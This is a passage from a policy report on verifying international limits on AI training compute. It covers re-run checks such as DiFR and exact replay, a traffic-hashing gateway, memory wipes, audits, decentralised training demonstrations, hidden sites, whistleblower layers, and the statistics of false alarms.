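where $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ the random number for that token, $T$ the temperature (a setting for how much randomness to allow) and $c$ the token that the prover claims the model chose. If the trusted copy would have picked the same token, $\delta$ is zero. If rounding swapped two tokens that were nearly tied, $\delta$ is slightly above zero. A token that the declared model would hardly ever have picked gives a large $\delta$.

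Since the trusted copy always continues from the prover's text, one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. The verifier caps extreme values, averages $\delta$ over many tokens and compares the average with results from trusted runs on acceptable hardware. If the average is clearly higher, the record is probably false.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They collected about a million tokens from each model in each of nine set-ups: the declared one, four honest variations that used different chips or software, and four that each contained one deliberate violation, such as storing the parameters with 4 bits instead of 16. Such violations matter for compute rules because a prover could run a version of its declared model that needs less computation and use the time saved for undeclared work.

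In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. The researchers rated detection on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 at detecting 4-bit parameters after 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because the altered model still picked the same token more than 95% of the time.

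The method worked less well when the verifier had to accept several kinds of hardware. For the largest model, differences between honest runs on A100 and H200 chips were big enough to hide the smallest violation in the main test, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Detection recovered when the verifier used the same set-up as the prover. One honest software package produced differences as large as those from the 8-bit violation, and the researchers left it out of their main results for that model. A treaty would have to specify which software is acceptable, since the size of the differences can't always distinguish an unusual but honest set-up from a violation.

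A simple way for the prover to cheat is to adjust a setting so that its text looks as probable as honest text on average. In tests, this defeated a check based only on average probability, but Token-DiFR still worked because it compares individual choices, which the seed almost completely fixes.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs far less text. The prover saves a short summary of the model's internal values for some tokens, and the verifier computes the same summary and measures the distance between the two. The method detected 4-bit parameters from two tokens. It confirms that the declared model processed the text but not that the model generated it, so a verifier would need both methods to check the whole process.

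DiFR works today for models whose parameters the verifier can obtain and whose provider shares its seeds. Its experiments cover only inference. Using it to check training logs would require separate tests, since rounding differences can build up from one update to the next.

### Exact replay and the cost of determinism

A stricter rule could require the prover to use software that always adds numbers in the same order, so that a re-run would match exactly. The main objection is that this would slow down all of the prover's work just to make a small sample of it checkable. Cankaya cites software from Thinking Machines Lab that makes results independent of batch size but reduces speed by about 20%. A slowdown of that size would be hard to justify, given that he wants the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% of the value of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

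Cankaya's reply is that the prover needn't force the order to stay the same if it records what determined the order. In his tests on Nvidia chips, repeated runs gave identical results whenever five things were the same: the chip model, the model's parameters, the way the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. It didn't matter which individual chip did the work. Of these, only the batch size normally changes while a model is serving users, so the prover has to log one extra number each time the model runs. (Some servers mix prefill and decode in one batch and would have to log a little more.)

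The one exception he found was programs that let circuits add their results to a total in whatever order they finish, which no log can reproduce. In his tests, only certain programs for models with compressed parameters did this, and one such model gave reproducible results after he switched programs.

The verifier doesn't necessarily need the same chips as the prover. Cankaya wrote software for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs. For a model with four billion parameters, it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values he compared in one part of the model. The verifier can also use an exact match to check the prover's claims about its set-up, since recomputing with the wrong batch size or software would usually change the last digits.

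The reply is convincing for inference but not yet for training. Cankaya didn't test training, and some common training programs add numbers in an unpredictable order. Alternatives exist, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that its own reproducible software for training and inference runs with little loss of speed. An independent test on a large training run would be much stronger evidence. Exact replay also requires the prover to disclose any custom software to the checking machine, so that machine's security matters more.

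### The Oxford gateway

These re-runs do not cover unlogged work. *Network taps*, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, can help because a hidden job is of little use to the prover unless its results leave the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a gateway through which all traffic between a data centre and the outside world would have to pass.

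As data leaves the site, the gateway first removes places where the prover could hide a message. Each packet includes details, such as port numbers, that the sender can partly choose. The gateway overwrites these with random values and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries as little information as possible. If either party controlled the random values, it could use them to send messages. Each party therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two to produce the random values.

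The gateway then hashes each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the original data. Later the verifier picks some hashes, and the prover has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared work and checks that it produces exactly that traffic. Any traffic the prover can't explain may have come from an undeclared job.

The prover wants to be sure that the verifier's hashing device isn't secretly sending out the prover's data, so a glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover computes the same hashes and compares them with this copy. The verifier uses another splitter to check that the prover's equipment hasn't altered the hashes on the way. Both sides can inspect a splitter because it is a piece of glass with no electronics.

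The verifier might also try to guess the content of short messages by computing the hashes of many likely ones. The design prevents this by making each hash cover at least ten tokens of text.

Storage seems affordable. The designers assume a site with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and an inefficient format that uses 200 bytes per token. The prover would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte disk, the disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. More efficient formats would reduce the total considerably.

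The gateway can't block every hidden message. A prover could still signal by faking hardware failures, but the designers estimate that this would carry only about a kilobit a day. The model's answers can leak much more. If the verifier allows for rounding noise when it re-runs the work, small choices of wording could carry about 0.1 bits per token. At a site with 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact replay would close most of this leak, so the gateway depends heavily on the work to make computation deterministic.

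Even a perfect gateway would only stop the results of hidden work from leaving through it. The site could still do the work, and someone could carry the results out on a disk or send them by radio, so the design assumes guards, searches and a sealed building. The design also does nothing about data centres the verifier doesn't know about.

The gateway is still a design. The researchers' software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while the site in their storage estimate would send out about 320 gigabits a second. Specialised hardware is much faster, and other groups have built devices that clean traffic at 100 gigabits a second. The German stock exchange already uses 60 taps to record and time its traffic. Nobody has yet combined the parts into a gateway and let experts attack it.

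### Wiping memory

In a *memory wipe*, the verifier sends a machine enough random data to fill all of its memory, then asks for pieces of that data from random positions. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine that returns every piece correctly has no room left for anything else. A hidden training run, which has to store its parameters for weeks, would lose them unless the prover had first copied them to another machine.

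The prover might also try to keep some of the random data on a different machine and fetch it when asked. The verifier can detect this by timing the replies. Cankaya estimates that reading a server's own memory takes up to about 200 nanoseconds, while a request to a neighbouring server takes one to two microseconds. The difference should be measurable with a probe close to the server, but he knows of no one who has demonstrated this between servers in a data centre. The alternative is to disconnect the machines from one another during the wipe.

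Wiping the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their disks would take hours. The machines can't do other work during a wipe, so the verifier would have to use wipes sparingly and without much warning. Afterwards the prover has to reload its declared model through the tapped cables, which gives the verifier a record of what went back in. Memory wipes are at an early stage, and the engineering company Amodo Design has run first experiments.

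### MIRI's system overview

Cankaya's working paper combines these parts into one system for an agreement between rival states. It assumes that each side has the best hackers in the world, that the prover's government and companies work together, and that a prover that cheats wants to stay hidden. Detecting a single violation is enough to expose the cheating, so random checks can deter it even if no single check is perfect.

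The system would place network taps around groups of a few hundred chips instead of around the whole site. The taps hash user requests entering a group and the answers leaving it, without interpreting their contents, and the prover and verifier both store the hashes. Later, the verifier picks a random set of hashes and sends its choice over a one-way link to an auditing room inside the prover's data centre. The prover then supplies the original data and the settings needed for an exact replay.

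The auditing room contains at least three small clusters with different hardware and software. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, runs the work again and checks whether the work followed the rules. A result leaves the room only if all the clusters reach the same result, so neither side has to trust a chip the other supplied. The result normally shows only that the chosen hashes passed.

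Each side still needs powerful AI chips for the re-runs and may not fully trust the ones it can buy. Cankaya proposes pairing these chips with a small, simple device that the side does trust. The device gives the AI chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, so a sabotaged chip can't fake a match by copying it. The device then compares the two answers itself.

A prover fails the audit outright if it can't supply data that matches a hash. If the re-run gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the work or the settings, or there may be a technical fault. If the clusters' results differ, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins. A dishonest verifier could leak information one bit at a time by deliberately causing mismatches, so the parties would have to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

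The system is easier to apply to inference than to training. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a model without exchanging much data with the rest of the site, so a tap at the group's edge records mostly text. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange gradients. The verifier would have to either put the whole cluster behind one set of taps or tap the much faster internal links, where it could probably record only random samples of the traffic. Engineers are still testing whether taps work reliably at those speeds. These limits leave a serious gap in verifying rules about training, although if the verifier can account for nearly all of a site's chips through inference, little capacity remains for a hidden run.

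The auditing room is also a risk for the prover, because it puts the prover's most valuable secrets alongside computers that the verifier controls. Leaking even a few bits could matter there, so the room would need stricter protection than the rest of the data centre. Cankaya's paper is a draft, and he asks outside experts to find its mistakes. It does not settle how to install the equipment securely or supply it with power. He hopes that governments could deploy such a system in weeks or months using parts that are already on sale. This seems optimistic because two hostile governments would have to test and accept the complete system, though the parts themselves may be ready that soon.

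*Zero-knowledge proofs* could eventually make the auditing room unnecessary. They prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result and reveal nothing else about it. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them were correct, a verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the work was false, even at a site with 200,000 GPUs.

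Karvonen and colleagues are much less optimistic about the same system, citing an estimate that proving a single 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation. The two estimates differ mainly because Cankaya assumes one proof for the whole text rather than a new proof for every token. One proof should be enough to show that the finished text is consistent with the declared model, which is also what DiFR checks. But zkLLM calculates with whole numbers, so its results don't exactly match the rounded numbers that real chips produce. Nobody has yet shown how to include the chips' rounding in such a proof with a practical amount of computation.

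## Detecting training spread across sites or hidden from inspectors

Meters, taps and re-runs only work at sites the verifier knows about. A developer could avoid them by splitting a training run across many small sites or running it in an undeclared data centre. At known sites, inspectors could at least make it hard for the chips to train together by limiting communication between them, because ordinary training needs far more communication than inference does.

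### Limiting the links between groups of chips

In ordinary training, chips may have to share updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Chips that serve a language model mostly send and receive text. MIRI therefore lists limiting *bandwidth*, the amount of data a link can carry each second, as one way to prevent large training runs. Inspectors would divide a site's chips into small groups, keep the fast links within each group and restrict the links between groups.

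*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes two ways to limit traffic between racks. Engineers could replace the fast cables with ones that carry about 100 megabytes a second, or inspectors could fit a simple device to each cable to check that traffic stays below 100 kilobytes a second. Even the stricter limit would probably allow a commercial text service. In late 2025 Google processed about 480 trillion tokens a month on roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, which works out at about 20 kilobytes of text a second for a rack with the capacity of 100 H100s. Images and video would need more.

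Take again the model with 100 billion parameters, whose update is 200 gigabytes. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is about 235,000 updates. If this model needed as many, and each full update crossed the link once, sending them would take:

| Link between groups | Speed | One update | 235,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
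| Fast data-centre network | 400 gigabytes/s | 0.5 seconds | 33 hours |
| Ordinary cables | 100 megabytes/s | 33 minutes | 15 years |
| Strict limit | 100 kilobytes/s | 23 days | 15,000 years |

Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips does not restrict training inside a group. At 40% utilisation, a group of 200 H100s could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about five months and $10^{25}$ in four years. Bandwidth limits therefore suit a high threshold like the EU's much better than the low cap in MIRI's draft treaty, unless the groups are very small.

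### Training that needs less communication

The table assumes that the groups exchange every update in full. In 2023 Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo, a method in which each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with the other groups'. They found that the groups could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Other methods compress what the groups send.

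A 500-fold reduction would cut the 15 years in the table to 11 days. Under the strict limit, sending the updates would still take 30 years, or less with compression. An inspector can't assume that a link too slow for ordinary training is too slow for all training.

These methods waste some compute, and the waste grows with the number of groups. Epoch AI reports that splitting a run into eight groups instead of one has the same effect as dividing its training compute by 1.5. If that trend continued, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one for the same result.

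Companies also have ordinary engineering reasons to develop these methods. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that lets groups of chips train without waiting for one another, so a breakdown in one group doesn't stop the rest. The real experiments used thousands of chips. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year, conventional training spent 40% of the available time on useful work, while training in 16 independent groups spent 86%. This resilience also means that a regulator who found and closed one site might not stop the run.

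*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training that policy papers often confuse. In *distributed* training, one organisation coordinates several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. In *decentralised* training, many contributors supply chips over the internet, and there may be no central organisation for a regulator to give orders to.

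A frontier training run can be spread across sites without being hidden. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, and satellite images could show every one of them. Each site would still train in the usual way internally, so power and network monitoring there should work as before. The regulator would also have to add up the compute from all the sites.

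Detecting a training run is harder if a customer splits it among cloud companies. Kryś and colleagues suggest looking at how much data each set of rented chips exchanges and with which internet addresses. The companies would have to share this information, however, and a customer could disguise the traffic pattern.

### The largest demonstrations

Several groups have now trained models over ordinary internet connections. The compute figure for Pluralis-8B comes from the formula $6ND$.

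| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | 82% of the time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | 94.5% of the time spent computing |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | 63% as efficient as a centralised run |

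The efficiency figures measure different things. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips, computed for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates. The 94.5% figure deducts only the time lost to waiting, so it leaves out any loss in how much the model learned from each step. The Pluralis figure, from *Agora* (2026), compares the tokens processed per unit of computing capacity with those of a centralised run on H100s. The Pluralis run took 40 days and used 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and the machines' owners joined and left as they liked.

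Covenant-72B is the stronger evidence for a regulator. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model of similar size trained centrally on almost twice as many tokens. It did worse on some other tests. The comparison isn't controlled, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so better training data may explain part of the result. Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest collaborative run of its kind, although Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, had already reported a "100b distributed training run".

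Covenant-72B used about half the compute that MIRI's draft treaty would allow and a thousandth of what the largest centralised runs use. Epoch AI found that compute in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. It doubts, however, that volunteers can gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough capacity at its peak for a run of about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 100 days. Such a run would be well below the frontier but over the EU threshold.

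### Reinforcement learning and what verification would have to add

Bandwidth limits would slow reinforcement learning much less than pre-training, because reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to generate and score attempts, which is inference and needs little communication. A site that appeared only to serve users could therefore still contribute to training.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that any one of three additions would make this impractical with current algorithms:

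- accounting for more than 95% of a site's computation or memory;
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes;
- re-running outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry anything undeclared.

For the first, the verifier would re-run a sample of declared requests, measure the chip time or memory they needed, scale that up to all the declared work and compare it with the site's capacity. It would have to allow for idle chips and time spent waiting for memory. The power-meter study by Kimpson, Baker and Graham suggests that 95% is demanding, since the lowest limit it found on hidden work was 5.9%, even with re-runs and other restrictions.

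Wiping servers every few minutes looks impractical if wiping a group of them takes tens of minutes, as Cankaya estimates. Precise re-runs seem more promising. In the DiFR tests, up to 2% of tokens in honest runs didn't match, which is far too many for this purpose, but exact replay could remove most of these mismatches for inference.

The post's author first called it an open question whether governments could introduce such checks quickly, then added that they probably could and that prototypes of some might appear within months. This is an informed guess based on about a week's research. The author also guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around the checks, if they can at all, unless AI greatly speeds up their research.

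### MIRI's analysis of hidden distributed training

The training limits in MIRI's draft treaty apply even when the chips are spread across sites, but the treaty requires registration only for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether a well-funded developer could train a large model on many clusters that are each too small to require registration. It uses a simulator that extrapolates results from published experiments to larger runs. The simulation assumes that each small cluster, or *node*, has a 100 Mbit/s internet connection, about 4,000 times slower than a typical data-centre link. It also assumes that the authorities are looking for hidden sites and that the developer has up to 740 days.

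The time limit comes from a model of the longest run worth doing:

$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I}$$

where $g_H$, $g_S$ and $g_I$ are the continuous annual growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. A developer that trains for longer than $T$ would do better to wait and start later with better chips, better algorithms or more money. At current growth rates $T$ is about four and a half months. Under the treaty, Rahman assumes that hardware would improve by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%, which gives about two years. A treaty that slows progress would therefore also give a hidden project more time to finish.

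The simulator then reduces the number of operations, $C$, by two factors:

$$C_{\text{quality}} = C \times \eta \times \chi$$

Here $\eta$ covers the losses from spreading the work out. The factor $\chi$ covers the losses from a small node's limited memory, which may force the developer to train too small a model on too much text. The middle columns below give the cheapest hardware that would match a centralised run of the target size when only $\eta$ is applied.

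| Target | Nodes | Hardware cost | Equivalent compute after both reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ |

(Two nodes do slightly more than the first target requires.) To match a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, the developer would perform about $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and the model would be only as good as one from an efficient centralised run of $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Legal thresholds count operations, so exceeding one this way is much easier than building a frontier model.

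The lower rows are also the least certain. Rahman based the main efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies. More cautious assumptions about one of the methods roughly halve the equivalent compute at 2,000 nodes. He also assumes that the developer has enough good text, which may not be true for the largest runs. The results for $10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP rest on much smaller extrapolations, since Covenant-72B's training compute was within a factor of about two of $10^{24}$ FLOP.

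Rahman has little hope of detecting a distributed training run from internet traffic. Most traffic is encrypted, and a node in a run above $10^{25}$ FLOP could need less than 40 Mbit/s, which is below the average upload speed of an American home. Limiting everyone's internet speed would be extreme. He recommends a chip registry with location checks, inspections at short notice, rewards for whistleblowers, ordinary intelligence work and a change to the treaty's definition of a cluster.

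The change would require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The original rule limited only speed, although memory determines how large a model a node can hold. Under the new rule, a developer would need about five times as many nodes to train a model of the same quality. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary, said this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. The full paper puts the increase at roughly 50% for a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

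MIRI concluded that all these measures together would make it "highly unlikely" that such a project could stay secret. That seems reasonable for thousands of nodes, which need many technicians and billions of dollars in purchases. It is less convincing for 34 nodes, which a small, loyal team might manage and which would hold only 544 chips, few enough to be missing from even a nearly complete registry. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies but not against states, and accepts that no single measure would defeat a determined government.

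### Undeclared sites

A government that wanted to cheat might prefer one hidden data centre to thousands of small nodes, because chips in one place can train at full efficiency. The time a run would take follows from the chip formula. At 40% utilisation and 1.5 kilowatts per chip:

| Hidden H100s | Power | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
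| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 50,000 | 75 MW | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses 5% as an example of how much of its country's compute a government might hide. For a country with a million H100-equivalents, that would be the 50,000 chips in the last row. Past intelligence estimates of concealed weapons such as tanks and warheads had a median error of 15%, according to the post. Its author expects chips to be easier to count than missiles, but even an estimate with a 5% error could miss all 50,000 hidden chips.

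Intelligence services would have evidence beyond a count. A 75-megawatt site needs visible cooling and a large power supply, and 50,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $1.5 billion. Rahman thinks investigators could easily notice a private company in a market economy making purchases on that scale, much as banks notice customers who split up payments to avoid reporting rules. A state could hide the spending in a military budget. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret project. A project that only repeated published methods would need fewer of them.

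Military sites are especially difficult because governments may refuse to admit inspectors even when they have nothing to hide. Barnett suggests that satellite images, studies of the power supply and records of chip deliveries could partly replace visits.

A data centre may be well known while its use is secret. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, because AI companies' rental agreements are sometimes confidential. A regulator who finds an unfamiliar data centre therefore still needs the owner's customer records.

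### Why detection may become harder

Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide whether they want to. Three of the trends he describes are directly relevant to detection.

More AI chips are reaching smaller countries and buyers, and smugglers' sales leave few records. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, but the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total, because a given training run needs only a fixed number. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips. Barnett thinks widespread dispersal would be hard to reverse.

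Low-communication training makes scattered chips more useful. Companies and smaller groups continue to publish better methods, which are hard to withdraw once published. Ansari warns that if this continues, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Kryś and colleagues are less pessimistic. They point out that these methods let a developer spread its chips out but don't reduce the number it needs, and that the companies with the most chips can adopt any improvement too.

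Better algorithms make the other two trends worse. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would take eight years to complete a $10^{26}$ FLOP run. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, a run started after two years of progress could reach the same capability in about 320 days. If it fell sixtyfold, a run started after one year would need only 48 days.

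Finding a hidden site after the training run has ended may also be of limited use, because inspectors could seize the chips and still fail to contain the model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single small cluster can run the finished model. The parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and no one knows how to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted.

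Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and that governments might recognise the point of no return only after passing it. He recommends acting early by locating existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. That uncertainty makes it hard to judge how urgent these steps are. Registering chips would be useful for export controls and ordinary regulation even if no government wanted a halt. Restricting sales to small buyers is harder to justify for those purposes, because it would immediately burden universities and small companies.

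## Deciding whether the evidence shows a violation

A verifier will usually have only indirect evidence that someone has broken a compute rule, such as an odd power reading, a re-run computation that doesn't match the log, or a rumour about an unfamiliar building. Any of these can have an innocent cause, so the verifier needs further evidence before it accuses anyone. That evidence is most useful when it comes from a method with different weaknesses from the first.

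### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six *layers*. Each layer is a set of similar methods that together address all four claims a verifier must confirm, from the accuracy of declared work to the absence of hidden data centres. A complete layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so the verifier would still have evidence if another layer failed.

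| Layer | Evidence | What it could catch if other layers failed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records that the chip makes and signs | Small discrepancies that outside sensors would miss | An insecure or sabotaged chip can produce false records |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips | Undeclared jobs on chips whose own records are false | Encryption can hide the traffic, and the strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
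| Analog sensors | Power draw, compared with re-runs of declared work | More activity than the declared work explains, even if the traffic is encrypted | Small jobs can hide within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Hidden sites, false logs and tampering with monitoring equipment | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | The same violations, when nobody volunteers a report | Some people lie well |
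| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Violations by a government that refuses to cooperate | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The layers are only partly independent. Taps and sensors cover only known sites, so both layers also need chip tracking and inspections to rule out hidden sites. Both would probably rely on small trusted clusters to analyse what they record, and a compromised cluster could undermine both.

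The last three layers rely on secrets being hard to keep in a large group. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors at OpenAI, and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254, though the companies count contributors differently. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of their employer's declarations in confidence, because employees can't report a declaration as false without knowing what it says. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them.

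Rewards could encourage more people to report violations. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The paper is about bans on AI research, but the same measures would work for compute rules.

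Interviews can expose a violation even when nobody wants to report it, since people who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a site. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the prover's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. According to Scher, arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means and prohibited interference with that monitoring.

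Staff can also reveal attempts to defeat the technical layers. A chip-manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip design, because it needs several approvals. This protection could weaken as AI systems take over engineering work and fewer people need to know about a project. People would probably still build and maintain the data centres, though.

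Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and workload classification as supplements to the six layers, because they are too easy to evade or too coarse to confirm any of the four claims. These methods can still push a cheating government towards riskier choices. For example, it could hide a data centre from satellites by building it under water, but few companies know how to do that, and their staff might reveal the project.

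A prover might also split a violation between a declared site and a hidden one, so that neither part looks large. The verifier could allow for this by setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined prover could get around the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress on them. An agreement signed in the near future would therefore depend heavily on whistleblowers and interviews.

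### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. As an illustration, suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 sites, of which 5 are breaking the rule. Its test is right 95% of the time for both kinds of site. On average it raises an alarm at 4.75 of the 5 violating sites and at 49.75 of the 995 honest ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

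$$\frac{0.95 \times 5}{0.95 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 995} = \frac{4.75}{54.5} \approx 9\%$$

A regulator who punished every site with an alarm would punish about ten honest operators for each violator.

Suppose the regulator runs a second, equally accurate test on the sites that failed the first. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test clears 95% of the honest sites in this group and flags 95% of the violators.

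| Sites that fail | Violators | Honest sites | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first test | 4.75 | 49.75 | 9% |
| Two independent tests | 4.5 | 2.5 | 64% |
| Three independent tests | 4.3 | 0.1 | 97% |
| Two tests, when half the first test's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second | 4.5 | 26 | 15% |

The last row shows how much it matters that the tests are independent. If a site runs bulk inference in a regular cycle, a second power meter may raise the same false alarm as the first. Re-running the site's declared work is a better second test because a regular power cycle wouldn't cause it to fail.

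Requiring more failed tests also lets more violators escape. A rule that requires one failed test misses 5% of violators, a rule that requires two misses about 10%, and a rule that requires three misses about 14%. A regulator could miss fewer by treating a failed first test as grounds for further checks even if the site passes the second, but it would then investigate more honest sites.

The regulator also won't know how many sites are breaking the rule, which affects what share of alarms are real. If 50 of the 1,000 sites were violators, half of the alarms from the first test would be real. If only one were, about 2% would be. Repeating the test adds false alarms. If the regulator ran it every month and the errors were independent, a compliant site would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The 95% accuracy is also an assumption, and real classifiers can do much worse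 against a disguise they haven't seen before.

### Assurance against secrecy

Collecting more evidence can reduce uncertainty about a violation, but it can also expose the prover's secrets. American and Soviet negotiators faced the same conflict in early 1963 while discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States was asking for seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, and each visit would also give them a chance to spy.

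Each number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise on the number might not have produced an agreement. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

Daley applies this history to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance. To check for undeclared runs, inspectors might need to see chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work. From these they could learn how quickly the other country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even brief compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when an analyst combines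 them with satellite images and hiring data. The country under inspection would also have to consider what future AI systems might infer from stored reports.

He argues that a stronger monitoring system could make an agreement harder to reach, because better analysis helps inspectors learn secrets as well as detect violations. A country that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then use this uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

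One reply is that a check can reveal an agreed fact and nothing else. Lawfare argues that cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs would let the United States and China check each other's compliance in this way, and the result could be a simple pass or fail. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has already used a similar approach, confidential computing, in a pilot of private safety evaluations with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined.

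Daley accepts the aim, which he calls *filterability*. Inspectors should be able to separate the fact they need from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that such methods would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state. The methods also can't control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

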